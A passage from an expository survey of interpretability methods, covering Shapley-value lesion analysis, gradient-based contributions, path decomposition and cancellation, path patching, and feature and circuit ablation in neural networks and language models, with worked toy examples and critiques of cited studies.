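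The three measures fit together simply for a pair:

φ₁ = (cost of ablating unit 1) − ½ · (interaction)

Any two of them are enough to calculate the third. With more units, a single number per pair is an average over the states of the other units, and it can hide interactions among three or more units.

Redundancy also affects how importance changes with operating conditions. Suppose that noise disables each unit in the redundant network independently with probability q. The network then fails only when both units fail, and ablating one of them in advance lowers performance by 0.4 · q · (1 − q). The drop is zero without noise and 0.1 when each unit fails half the time. The spare unit is therefore useful in a noisy network, even though ablating it has no effect in a quiet one.

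### Why the two rankings differed

Suppose that, in a simplified version of the game network, the agent scores 1 when it plays normally and 0 when it freezes. It freezes only when the link from −4 is present and the self-link is missing. Removing the link from −4 therefore changes the score only if the self-link is also removed, an effect that lesioning one link at a time would miss.

| | Self-link | Link from −4 |
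|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern in the real network. The self-link had the highest Shapley value of any link, the link from −4 had a large negative value, and the two had the strongest synergy of any pair. Single lesions had not revealed the harmful link because cutting it makes no difference while the self-link suppresses neuron 0.

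"Synergy" is a slightly misleading word for this pair. The network can do nothing with both links that it could not do with neither. Their interaction is positive only because one link undoes the damage the other causes.

The ranking of the neurons is harder to explain. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, although lesioning it alone had almost no effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute its importance to the self-link, but lesioning neuron 0 also removes the harmful link, so the agent should still play normally. The high value must come mostly from networks in which other neurons were also missing, and the freezing mechanism does not explain why neuron 0 helped in those.

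They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. Larger changes tended to go with larger drops in score, but there was no such relation with the Shapley values. The first result is weak confirmation of a ranking based on single lesions, because both measurements come from the same lesions and would miss the same interactions. Someone who had done only single lesions could easily have overlooked this.

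### Interactions in larger models

Many ablation studies report damage rather than performance, which makes interactions easy to misread. Removing both units lowers performance by 0.4 in both the redundant and the synergistic network above. This is more than the sum of the separate drops in the redundant network (0 + 0) and less than the sum in the synergistic one (0.4 + 0.4). Damage larger than the sum therefore indicates redundancy, and smaller damage indicates synergy.

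*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) appears to interpret this in the opposite way. The researchers removed features three at a time from a model trained on data about individual cells. Of 5,000 measured effects on other features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each feature separately, and 0.14% were larger. The paper treats the smaller effects as redundancy and concludes that nothing in the model requires several of these features at once. But if something does require all three, removing one already disables it, and removing the other two has no further effect. The results are therefore at least as consistent with features that depend on one another as with features that duplicate one another.

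Redundancy and synergy can occur in the same network. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten attention heads in GPT-2-small. Heads with interchangeable roles were mostly redundant. The strongest synergy was between two heads with different roles, which together suppressed competing words in a way neither could alone. The paper concludes that one number per head is not enough, which the two invented networks also suggest.

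When many units carry the same information, removing what they share is a better test than removing one unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which one unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit hardly changed the model's predictions. But removing the direction that carried the distinction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across all the units in the layer, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. With single-unit ablation alone, the researchers would have concluded that the model did not use the distinction.

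### Sampling the orders

Testing every combination of lesions is impractical in all but the smallest networks. The game network's 19 neurons have 524,288 combinations, and its 51 links have more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead drew 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the links, then averaged each element's effect over those orders. This required about 70,000 combinations of lesions with 16 games each, for a total of more than a million games.

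Random sampling gives the right answer on average, but halving the error takes about four times as many orders. Interactions take even more computation because there are 1,275 pairs of links. The researchers used only 100 orders for interactions, and searched for Sprague effects only among those more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary and affected how many Sprague effects they found.

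Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, had already applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They used two shortcuts, each of which made the calculation roughly ten times faster. They counted any contribution to a network with only a few working filters as zero, because such a network performs at chance whichever filters still work. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it was among the 100 most important.

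Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Shapley values were better than weight size, activity or single ablation for finding the filters that mattered for one class, such as zebras. Reducing overall accuracy to chance required removing half as many filters when they were chosen by Shapley value as when they were chosen by a gradient-based method. This comparison favours Shapley values somewhat because the test removes many filters together, whereas single ablation measures exactly the effect of removing one.

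The values also depended strongly on the condition. Ghorbani and Zou recalculated them for a different score, the success rate of adversarial attacks minus the network's accuracy on ordinary images. The rank correlation with the original values was only 0.3. Removing the 16 filters that most helped the attacker cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou caution that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack.

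In another network, which classified faces by gender, some filters had negative values for accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender. Removing them raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original data. These filters improved accuracy on one set of faces and reduced it on another, so a single importance value would have been wrong for both.

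### What a unit adds at each moment

A Shapley value normally describes a unit's effect on a single score, but v can also be a signal that changes over time. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) recorded a network's output at every time step under many combinations of lesions. For each step, they subtracted the output without a unit from the output with it, then averaged the differences over the sampled orders. This gave each unit a contribution curve, and the curves added up to the network's output.

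They began with a single artificial neuron that received 30 sine waves. When the neuron only added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave, and when it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it passed the sum through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions no longer had the same shape as the waves.

Two inputs are enough to show why. Suppose one input is 1, and compare its contribution for different values of the other:

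| Other input | Output, tanh(sum) | Contribution of the input that is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

For example, when the other input is 3, the input of 1 raises the output by 0.76 if it comes first but by only 0.004 if it comes second, because the output is by then close to its limit. The average is 0.38. The input's activity is the same in all three rows, so one could not tell from a recording of that activity alone how much the input contributes.

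Fakhar and colleagues then studied an *echo state network*, a recurrent network with fixed random internal weights, in which training adjusts only the weights that combine the units' activity into an output. The network had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic signal. Correlations between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, with some near zero, and units with very similar activity could have quite different contributions. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution to the output was large.

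Output weights explain part of this. The unit with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. This pattern recurred in 50 networks with different random starting points.

Multiplying each unit's activity by its output weight also gives numbers that add up to the output. But this product measures only the unit's direct effect on the output. The units influence one another, and the output feeds back into the network, so removing one unit changes the activity of the others. The Shapley calculation includes these indirect effects.

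Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each lesion to keep the damaged networks stable, which makes the contributions harder to interpret. Each contribution measures what a unit adds when the output layer can compensate for its loss, so it falls somewhere between the effect of ablation and the effect of removal before training. A unit that was vital to the original network could have a small contribution if other units could easily replace it.

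A unit can also contribute to the output without improving performance. It might add a large wave that makes the signal less accurate.

### From curves to images

The output can have dimensions other than time, such as the width and height of an image. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated each filter's contribution to every pixel of faces produced by an image generator, and named the resulting maps *Shapley modes*. Filters in early layers contributed to large facial features, and those in late layers to edges, textures and colours. The researchers then removed groups of filters with similar maps. Removing the filters for teeth made the generated faces smile with closed lips, and removing those for brown hair made people blond. An ablation can thus change a network's output without making it look abnormal, and a test that checked only whether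 the faces were realistic would have missed these changes.

The same study shows how training conditions can change the distribution of importance. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with or without a penalty on large weights, and calculated an index of how widely the work was spread:

D = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ) / log(N), where pᵢ = φᵢ² / Σⱼ φⱼ²

N is the number of neurons. D is 0 if only one neuron contributes and 1 if all contribute equally. If ten neurons out of 100 contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, D is 0.5.

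Networks trained with a penalty had lower values of D because a few neurons contributed to many digits and most contributed almost nothing. This concentration made the networks more fragile. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons reduced their accuracy to chance, while networks trained without a penalty still reached 50%. D is an aggregate feature computed from lesions rather than activity, so it reflects what the network depends on. But all the networks scored above 90% when intact, so the correlation between D and the penalty does not show that relying on a few neurons improves accuracy.

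The penalty also affected how well weight size predicted importance. With the penalty on absolute weights, neurons with larger weights reliably had higher Shapley values. Without any penalty, the correlation was almost zero in networks with up to 50 neurons, which is about the minimum needed to do the task well. Zhou and colleagues' finding that weight size predicts ablation damage may therefore hold only for networks trained in certain ways.

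Dixit and colleagues also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight subnetworks called *experts*. Each layer uses two of its experts for each piece of text. Removing one expert in the first layer reduced average accuracy on simple tasks by 16%, while removing all seven others caused no significant drop.

The researchers ranked the 256 experts by their contributions to plain arithmetic and tested the ranking on school mathematics problems written in words. Removing a single top expert did about as much harm as removing the 70 lowest-ranked, which reduced accuracy by 14%. The ranking was less reliable at the bottom. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by an average of 4%. An expert that contributes little to arithmetic may still help the network interpret the question. The analysis took almost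 nine days on one graphics processor, even with only 1,000 sampled orders.

### Working backwards from success

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, use the same kind of lesion data to infer which units were probably working, given that the network performed well, whereas ordinary ablation measures how well a network performs when certain units are missing.

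A *mask* is a list of which units are working and which are silenced. If the network scores p with a given mask, the mask receives a weight of p/(1 − p), and dividing by the total of all the weights turns these into probabilities. A score of 0.95 makes a mask 19 times as probable as a score of 0.5. Adding up the probabilities of all the masks in which unit i is working gives qᵢ, and the unit's importance is

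importance = 1 + qᵢ · log₂(qᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) · log₂(1 − qᵢ)

This is 0 when qᵢ = 0.5, so knowing that the network succeeded doesn't help predict whether the unit was working. It approaches 1 when success almost always requires the unit to be in one particular state, either on or off.

This measure gives each unit in the two invented networks an importance of 0.06 when either unit is enough and 0.35 when both are necessary. Unlike the Shapley value, it separates the two networks, but like single ablation, it makes the redundant units look nearly useless. The full set of probabilities does show the redundancy, since the mask that silences both units has a probability of only 3.6%, compared with 12.8% if the units were independent.

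Nam and colleagues tested the method on a small network that answers 36 types of question about 350 animals. They silenced combinations of the 24 units that represent the type of question. A unit's importance correlated at 0.661 with its activity, but many highly active units had low importance. Knowing whether one unit was working reduced uncertainty about the type of question by only about 4%, while knowing which of the 24 were working reduced it by 83%. The network therefore seems to represent questions by combinations of units.

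For a layer of 24 units, the exact calculation covered almost 17 million masks and took nearly 100 hours of processor time. A second network, which learned to propose probable masks, gave similar results with about 1% of the computing. The researchers chose the weight p/(1 − p) partly because it agreed better with other measures of the network, and another choice would change the importance values. They have tested the method on only one type of model.

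### Transistors that only one game needs

Even a complete set of lesions can give a misleading picture of how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers fully understand this chip, so the researchers could check their conclusions. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

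Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Some of these removals stopped only one game, and by the usual logic of lesion studies, the transistors involved would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need while starting up. The result would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

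Recording the transistors' activity did not help either. Some responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag cite this study as a reason to lesion combinations, but combinations would not solve this problem. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would have a positive Shapley value for Donkey Kong and could have a value of zero for the other games. The mistake is to infer that the transistor's job is to run Donkey Kong because the game fails without it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point with a story about a researcher who examines computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that a working display requires the video card, but not how the computer works.

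The best reply is that lesions can show that a behaviour depends on a part without showing what the part computes. This chip cannot start Donkey Kong without certain transistors, which is useful to know when deciding which parts to protect or remove. Functional importance, as defined here, is also a claim about dependence under a stated condition. The microprocessor results are a good reason to test more conditions before generalising, and Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game.

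Finding the mechanism takes other evidence. In the Space Invaders network, the Shapley values singled out two of the 51 links but did not show what those links did. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked that out by cutting the self-link and recording the neurons. They saw the output for doing nothing rise above the others.

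## Contributions and cancelling paths inside a network

Lesions show how a network behaves without certain units. Researchers can also trace how much each unit adds to the output while the whole network is working.

A very active unit has no effect on the output if the units it feeds stay below their threshold or are already at their maximum. Its effects can also cancel. Suppose a unit excites two others, one of which raises the output by 5 while the other lowers it by 5. The first unit's net effect is zero, even though both of its connections carry strong signals.

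### Adding up gradients from a baseline

A simple way to estimate a unit's effect is to multiply its activity by the *gradient* of the output with respect to that unit, which is how much the output changes per small change in the unit's activity. This fails when the output has reached a limit. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = 2x and the output is y = min(h, 1). At x = 1, h is 2 and y is 1. A small change in h leaves y at 1, so the gradient and the product are both zero, although y depends entirely on h.

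Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, solve this problem by starting from a *baseline* input, such as a black image, and changing it gradually into the actual input. If x′ is the baseline and x the actual input, the inputs along the way are x′ + α(x − x′), with α rising from 0 to 1. The contribution of a hidden unit h is

C_h = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

The first factor is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, and the second is how quickly the unit changes along the way. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 as h rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2, so the contribution is 1. A contribution can also be negative, whereas the activity of a rectified unit never is, even when the unit lowers the output.

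The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the total change in the output:

Σ_h C_h = y(x) − y(x′)

This property is called *completeness*. It holds if every route from the input to the output passes through the layer. Shapley values also add up to the change in the output but can divide it differently, so completeness does not make this the only correct way to divide the total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared contributions with ablations in an image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 photographs, they ablated the ten filters with the highest contributions and measured the drop in the score of the predicted class. Contributions correlated with these drops at 0.79. When they repeated the test with the most active filters, the correlation between activity and the drop in score was only 0.07. Removing an average of 3.7 high-contribution filters was enough to change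 the predicted class.

Activity times gradient did even better, with a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours it, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means the simpler measure may be the better choice for predicting single ablations.

### Groups of units that contribute together

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of units that contribute together. For each image, their method, CODEC, first calculates each channel's contribution to the network's top-scoring class. They applied it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and also to a vision transformer and models of the retina.

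To find the groups, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components. If c is the list of channel contributions for one image, the autoencoder minimises

‖c − D·z‖²

Each column of D is a group with a weight for every channel, and z gives the strength of each group in that image. A threshold sets weak values of z to zero, so each image contains only some of the groups. The autoencoder does not use class labels. Melander and colleagues matched groups to classes afterwards by checking which groups were strongest on images of each class.

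They also trained autoencoders on activations and compared the two kinds of group by ablation. For each class, they removed the channels with the largest weights in the best-matching group, then measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random. With groups based on contributions, they had to remove fewer channels to destroy the network's ability to recognise the class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy while leaving other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that accurately classified black widows and nothing else.

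One autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in contributions and the other explained 84% of the variance in activations, so a poor fit does not explain the weaker results for activations. But contributions have an advantage because their calculation includes the network's output. The groups also came only from positive contributions, which favours channels that support the predicted class. The experiment is still good evidence that contributions help to find the channels a class depends on, which activity alone can miss.

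### When active features stop being useful

The vision transformer gave a more surprising result. It has 12 blocks, and each block adds its output to a running set of features called the *residual stream*. Melander and colleagues looked for groups of these features in every block. With both methods, the groups matched image classes better in deeper blocks, and groups based on activations matched the classes better than groups based on contributions.

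Ablation gave the opposite ranking. Removing contribution-based groups hurt performance on the target class more selectively as depth increased. Removing activation-based groups had little selective effect, and in the deeper half of the network it hurt performance on the randomly chosen class more than on the target class. The most active features in late layers therefore carried information about the class but were not the ones that helped the network predict it.

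Someone relying on correlations would have concluded that the activation-based groups became more important with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that these features may suppress the class they represent, as some inhibitory neurons do. The results fit this explanation, but greater damage to another class does not prove it. The test was fairly small, with six trials per layer, each using ten target classes and ten images per class.

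Effects were weaker in the transformer's other components, partly because signals can bypass them through the residual stream. Removing all units of this kind from one block reduced performance by only about 10%.

### Following a path through every layer

A unit's contribution combines everything that happens between it and the output. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide it further into the contributions of individual paths. A path starts at one input and passes through one unit in each layer. Its contribution is

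C_path = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) · … · (∂A₁/∂A₀) · (dA₀/dα) dα

A₀ is the input at the start of the path, A_L is the output, and the other A's are the activities of the units in between. Each gradient covers only the direct effect of one unit on the next. The contributions of all the paths through a unit sum to that unit's contribution, and those of all the paths in the network sum to the total change in the output. Liu and colleagues note that the formula is equivalent to an earlier measure called influence paths, but they add the guarantee that the sums agree at every level.

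Their simplest example has inputs a and b, a hidden unit c = ab, and the output

d = a + b − ab

Each input affects d directly and also through c. With a baseline of zero, the direct paths contribute a and b, while the two paths through c contribute −ab/2 each.

At a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The direct path from a contributes 1. For the path through c, the gradient of c with respect to a is the current value of b, which rises from 0 to 2 along the way, and c lowers the output. The contribution is therefore

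−∫₀¹ 2α dα = −1

The two paths from a cancel, so its total contribution is zero. The paths from b contribute 2 and −1, so all four sum to 1, as completeness requires.

This cancellation depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a = 0 and b = 2, then b stays at 2 throughout, the path from a through c contributes −2, and the total contribution of a is −1. Both answers are correct, but they divide up different changes in output, from 0 to 1 with the first baseline and from 2 to 1 with the second.

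### Finding the strongest paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 units has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ of them, far too many to check one by one.

Liu and colleagues therefore search for the strongest paths without listing them all. They first work backwards from the output to find the largest possible effect of any route onwards from each unit, at every step between the baseline and the input. This gives an upper limit on the contribution of any path that extends a given partial path. The search always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path has a larger contribution than every remaining limit, it is the strongest path left.

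For example, suppose a complete path contributes 0.15 and no extension of the remaining partial paths can contribute more than 0.10. The search can then accept the complete path without examining the others. It compares absolute values because contributions can be negative.

Finding the strongest 100,000 paths through the 12-layer network took 11 minutes on a laptop. But the method isn't guaranteed to be fast in the worst case, and memory is a serious obstacle for larger models. In GPT-2-small, storing the gradients between individual units for one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

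Choosing the most important units layer by layer is an inefficient way to find the strongest paths. In a network with three hidden layers, this approach had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as requested before it found all the strongest ones. A strong path can pass through a unit whose total contribution is small, because other paths through that unit may cancel it.

### A silent unit in a digit classifier

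Liu and colleagues found such a unit in a small network that recognised handwritten digits with over 95% accuracy. It was in the first of three hidden layers, each with 128 units. On images of the digit 3, the unit was highly active but contributed very little to the network's score for 3.

There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from this unit through the next two layers to that score. Many were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for the scores for 8 and 9, on which the unit had a large net effect. Some second-layer units also had little net effect because strong paths through them cancelled, while others had only weak paths.

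Liu and colleagues chose this unit partly because its activity and contribution were poorly correlated, so it may not be typical. They therefore measured cancellation for every unit in the first layer, across all 100 combinations of the digit shown and the score measured:

cancellation = (P + N) / |P − N|

P is the sum of the positive contributions, and N is the size of the sum of the negative ones. If P is 10 and N is 9, cancellation is 19. If every contribution has the same sign, cancellation is 1. Cancellation was roughly three times as high for complete paths as for each unit's connections to the next layer alone. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly identical results.

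Some of this increase follows from the formula, because splitting a contribution into smaller parts can raise P + N but never lower it, while P − N stays the same. Thousands of paths with random signs would also largely cancel, so a comparison with untrained networks would help to show how much cancellation comes from learning. The analysis explains why the unit has little net effect, but the cancellation could be a by-product. To find out whether the network depends on the cancellation, researchers would have to train networks with less of it and compare their accuracy.

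Using a grey, white or average image as the baseline instead of a black one made little difference to the main result. The positive and negative totals were similar, and the strongest paths were mostly the same. On a few images, however, almost every path changed sign. The unit's activity on these images lay between its activity on the two baselines, so the change from baseline was positive for one and negative for the other.

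### Opposing paths in a model of the retina

Cancellation is easier to interpret in the retina, where neuroscientists already know of inhibition that cancels excitation. For example, some retinal cells respond when an object moves but not when the whole scene moves, because inhibition then cancels their response.

Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict how 36 mouse ganglion cells, which carry signals from the retina to the brain, responded to natural films. Each of its two hidden layers had 16 channels representing cell types, so 256 paths led to each ganglion cell. For the cell they examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths passed through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. Inhibition and excitation peaked at the same moment, which suggests that inhibition sharpened the response rather than suppressing it constantly.

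Melander and colleagues had already found groups of contributing channels in similar models. Their method treats each layer separately, so it cannot show how signals passing through particular first-layer channels combine in the second layer.

Excitation and inhibition opposed each other in all 36 cells. Their combined size was a median of 6.2 times the net output, and inhibition made up 45% of that combined size. The pattern of paths differed between cells that respond to increases in light and cells that respond to decreases. For the cell examined most closely, a second network trained from a different random starting point gave nearly the same results.

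These contributions come from a model that predicts some cells' responses much better than others'. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.42 with the recorded responses, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. A real retina could produce similar responses through different paths, so the results are more useful for choosing which retinal cells to silence in experiments than as evidence of how the retina works.

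### Contribution compared with removal

Contributions describe the intact network, so they do not show what removing a unit would do. In the toy network, a contributes zero at a = 1 and b = 2 when the baseline is zero, but setting a to zero raises the output from 1 to 2. The Shapley value of a is also zero, because it averages the effect of adding a before b, which raises the output by 1, and the effect of adding it after b, which lowers the output by 1.

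*Path patching* measures the effect of removal more directly. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) give every path its own copy of the input, so they can replace the input to some paths while the rest still receive the original. In the toy network, this means writing the output as a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂ and changing each of the four copies separately. The table shows the results of replacing copies with zero at a = 1 and b = 2.

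| Path | Contribution | Effect of the path when all others are present | Effect of the path when all others are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a directly to d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a through c to d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b through c to d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b directly to d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Only the contributions add up to the output of 1. Removing either path through c eliminates the whole product, so the second column of numbers counts the product twice. A single path through c has no effect by itself, so the last column omits the product. The contribution gives each path half of the product, which is also its Shapley value in this network. In a linear network, no path's effect depends on the others, so contributions, path patching and Shapley values all agree, but they are not guaranteed to agree in other networks.

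In the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues patched the silent unit's 100 strongest paths under about 3,000 combinations of changes to other units, and the paths' contributions closely matched the effects of patching. Patching all the positive or all the negative paths at once also changed the output by about as much as their contributions predicted. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one unit in one small network. The agreement may be weaker in language models, where other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

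Contributions can also mislead about the effect of small changes to the input. At the same point in the toy network, a slight increase in a lowers the output, although the contribution of a is zero. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem extends to any method that divides an output among the inputs and satisfies completeness and one other common condition. Under any such method, two sufficiently flexible models can give an input the same contribution even though raising that input raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other.

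Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this is also a practical problem. In neural networks trained on real data, two widely used complete methods predicted whether raising an input would raise the output about as well as random guessing. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The researchers recommend changing the input and running the model again, which measures the effect directly.

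Rerunning a large model for every component takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use *attribution patching*, which estimates the effects of many interventions from one gradient calculation. This brings back the problem of relying on the gradient at a single point. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, so measuring a few effects exactly could remove much of it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flagged 7% to 19% of components in three language models as unreliable. Correcting only these reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

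The reliability of the estimates can vary greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots using images and written instructions. The estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other.

Cancellation can also hide important components from attribution patching. The gradients of a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers may nearly cancel, even if changing the component would make a large difference to the output. *AtP* (2024) reduces this problem by setting the gradient through a later layer to zero, which breaks the cancellation. Of the three most important missed components that this correction recovered, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

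## Features and circuits in large pretrained models

Language models have too many units to lesion in every combination, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers often study features and circuits instead. In this literature, a *feature* is a pattern of activity across many units, such as one that appears when a text mentions Paris. It is much narrower than an aggregate feature, which summarises a whole network. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model.

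Researchers usually find features with sparse autoencoders, which Melander and colleagues used to group channels. Here the autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity h at one point from a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ, so ablating it means subtracting its part of the activity:

h_ablated = h − zⱼ · dⱼ

The later layers then run on the altered activity. An autoencoder never reconstructs h perfectly, but subtracting from h itself keeps whatever the reconstruction missed, so the autoencoder's errors do not count as damage.

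### Features that recur across tasks

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for features that help a language model follow a pattern given in its prompt. They used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, and four tasks:

- *Copying*: find an earlier occurrence of a random phrase and repeat the word that followed it.
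- *Labelling*: give the label that the prompt assigned to a group of trigger words.
- *Rules*: complete a rule about invented categories.
- *Translation*: translate a word after seeing a few examples.

They kept a feature if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and was consistently active across prompts built from different templates or word mappings. This left between 4 and 78 of about 65,000 features, depending on the task and the type of autoencoder. Some features recurred across tasks. With one type of autoencoder, 40% of the features kept for either copying or labelling were kept for both.

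Hoang and colleagues treat this recurrence as only an association. A feature could be active on every prompt because it responds to something the prompts share, such as their format. The selection also used only examples the model answered correctly, so it could not show whether the features were missing when the model failed.

They therefore ablated each selected set together, at the last position in the prompt. For comparison, they also ablated 20 random sets of the same size, drawn from other features with similar activation frequency and average strength. The table shows the percent accuracy after ablating the selected set, followed by the average for the matched random sets. Accuracy before ablation was 100%, since they tested only examples the model got right.

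| Task | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Labelling | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Rules | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

Ablating the selected features did more damage than the average matched set in all 12 combinations, with drops of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

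The matching matters because most features are inactive on any given input, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Ablating almost any set of active features would therefore do more damage than ablating an unmatched random set. Zeroing a feature that is active on nearly every prompt may also cause the spoofing that Li and Janson described. The matched control makes it unlikely that the damage came merely from removing that many strong, frequently active features.

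The match was probably imperfect, because the most consistently active features had already been selected. The control also cannot show whether each selected feature is necessary, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. Nor can it show whether the set matters specifically for these tasks, since a model might need the same features to produce any sensible answer.

The choice of autoencoder also affects the result. Removing 25 features from the ReLU autoencoder lowered labelling accuracy by 23.5 points, while removing nine from the TopK autoencoder lowered it by 81.6 points. The language model and the task were the same, so the importance of "the features that recur" depends on the method used to define them.

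### Circuits that many tasks need

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated which components mattered most and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

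They first compared ablating the circuit with ablating a random set that had the same number of components of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / (intact accuracy)

When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, the circuits were highly consistent. With one extraction method, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's list. Ablating the circuits usually did more damage than ablating the random sets. For Boolean logic the difference was small, even though, according to the estimates, the same components were active across logic problems.

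Li and Subramani then ablated the circuits of other tasks. With the same method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. If the task is addition, both circuits could be important for it, but such a small difference gives little reason to call either one the addition circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common. Fourteen were blocks of neurons and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text.

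Circuits made of individual neurons gave nearly the opposite result. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit, but the circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for each example. A group of neurons can therefore matter a great deal for a task even if the model uses mostly different neurons from one example to the next, and screening for consistency first would probably discard such a group.

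### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also change with the operating condition even when the computation does not. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They varied how common the task's words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands plus a control condition that mixed the bands. Word lengths had the same distribution in every band.

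Makou and colleagues extracted circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tries removing one connection at a time. To remove a connection, ACDC replaces its signal with the signal from a prompt in which random words have replaced the repeated phrase. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total.

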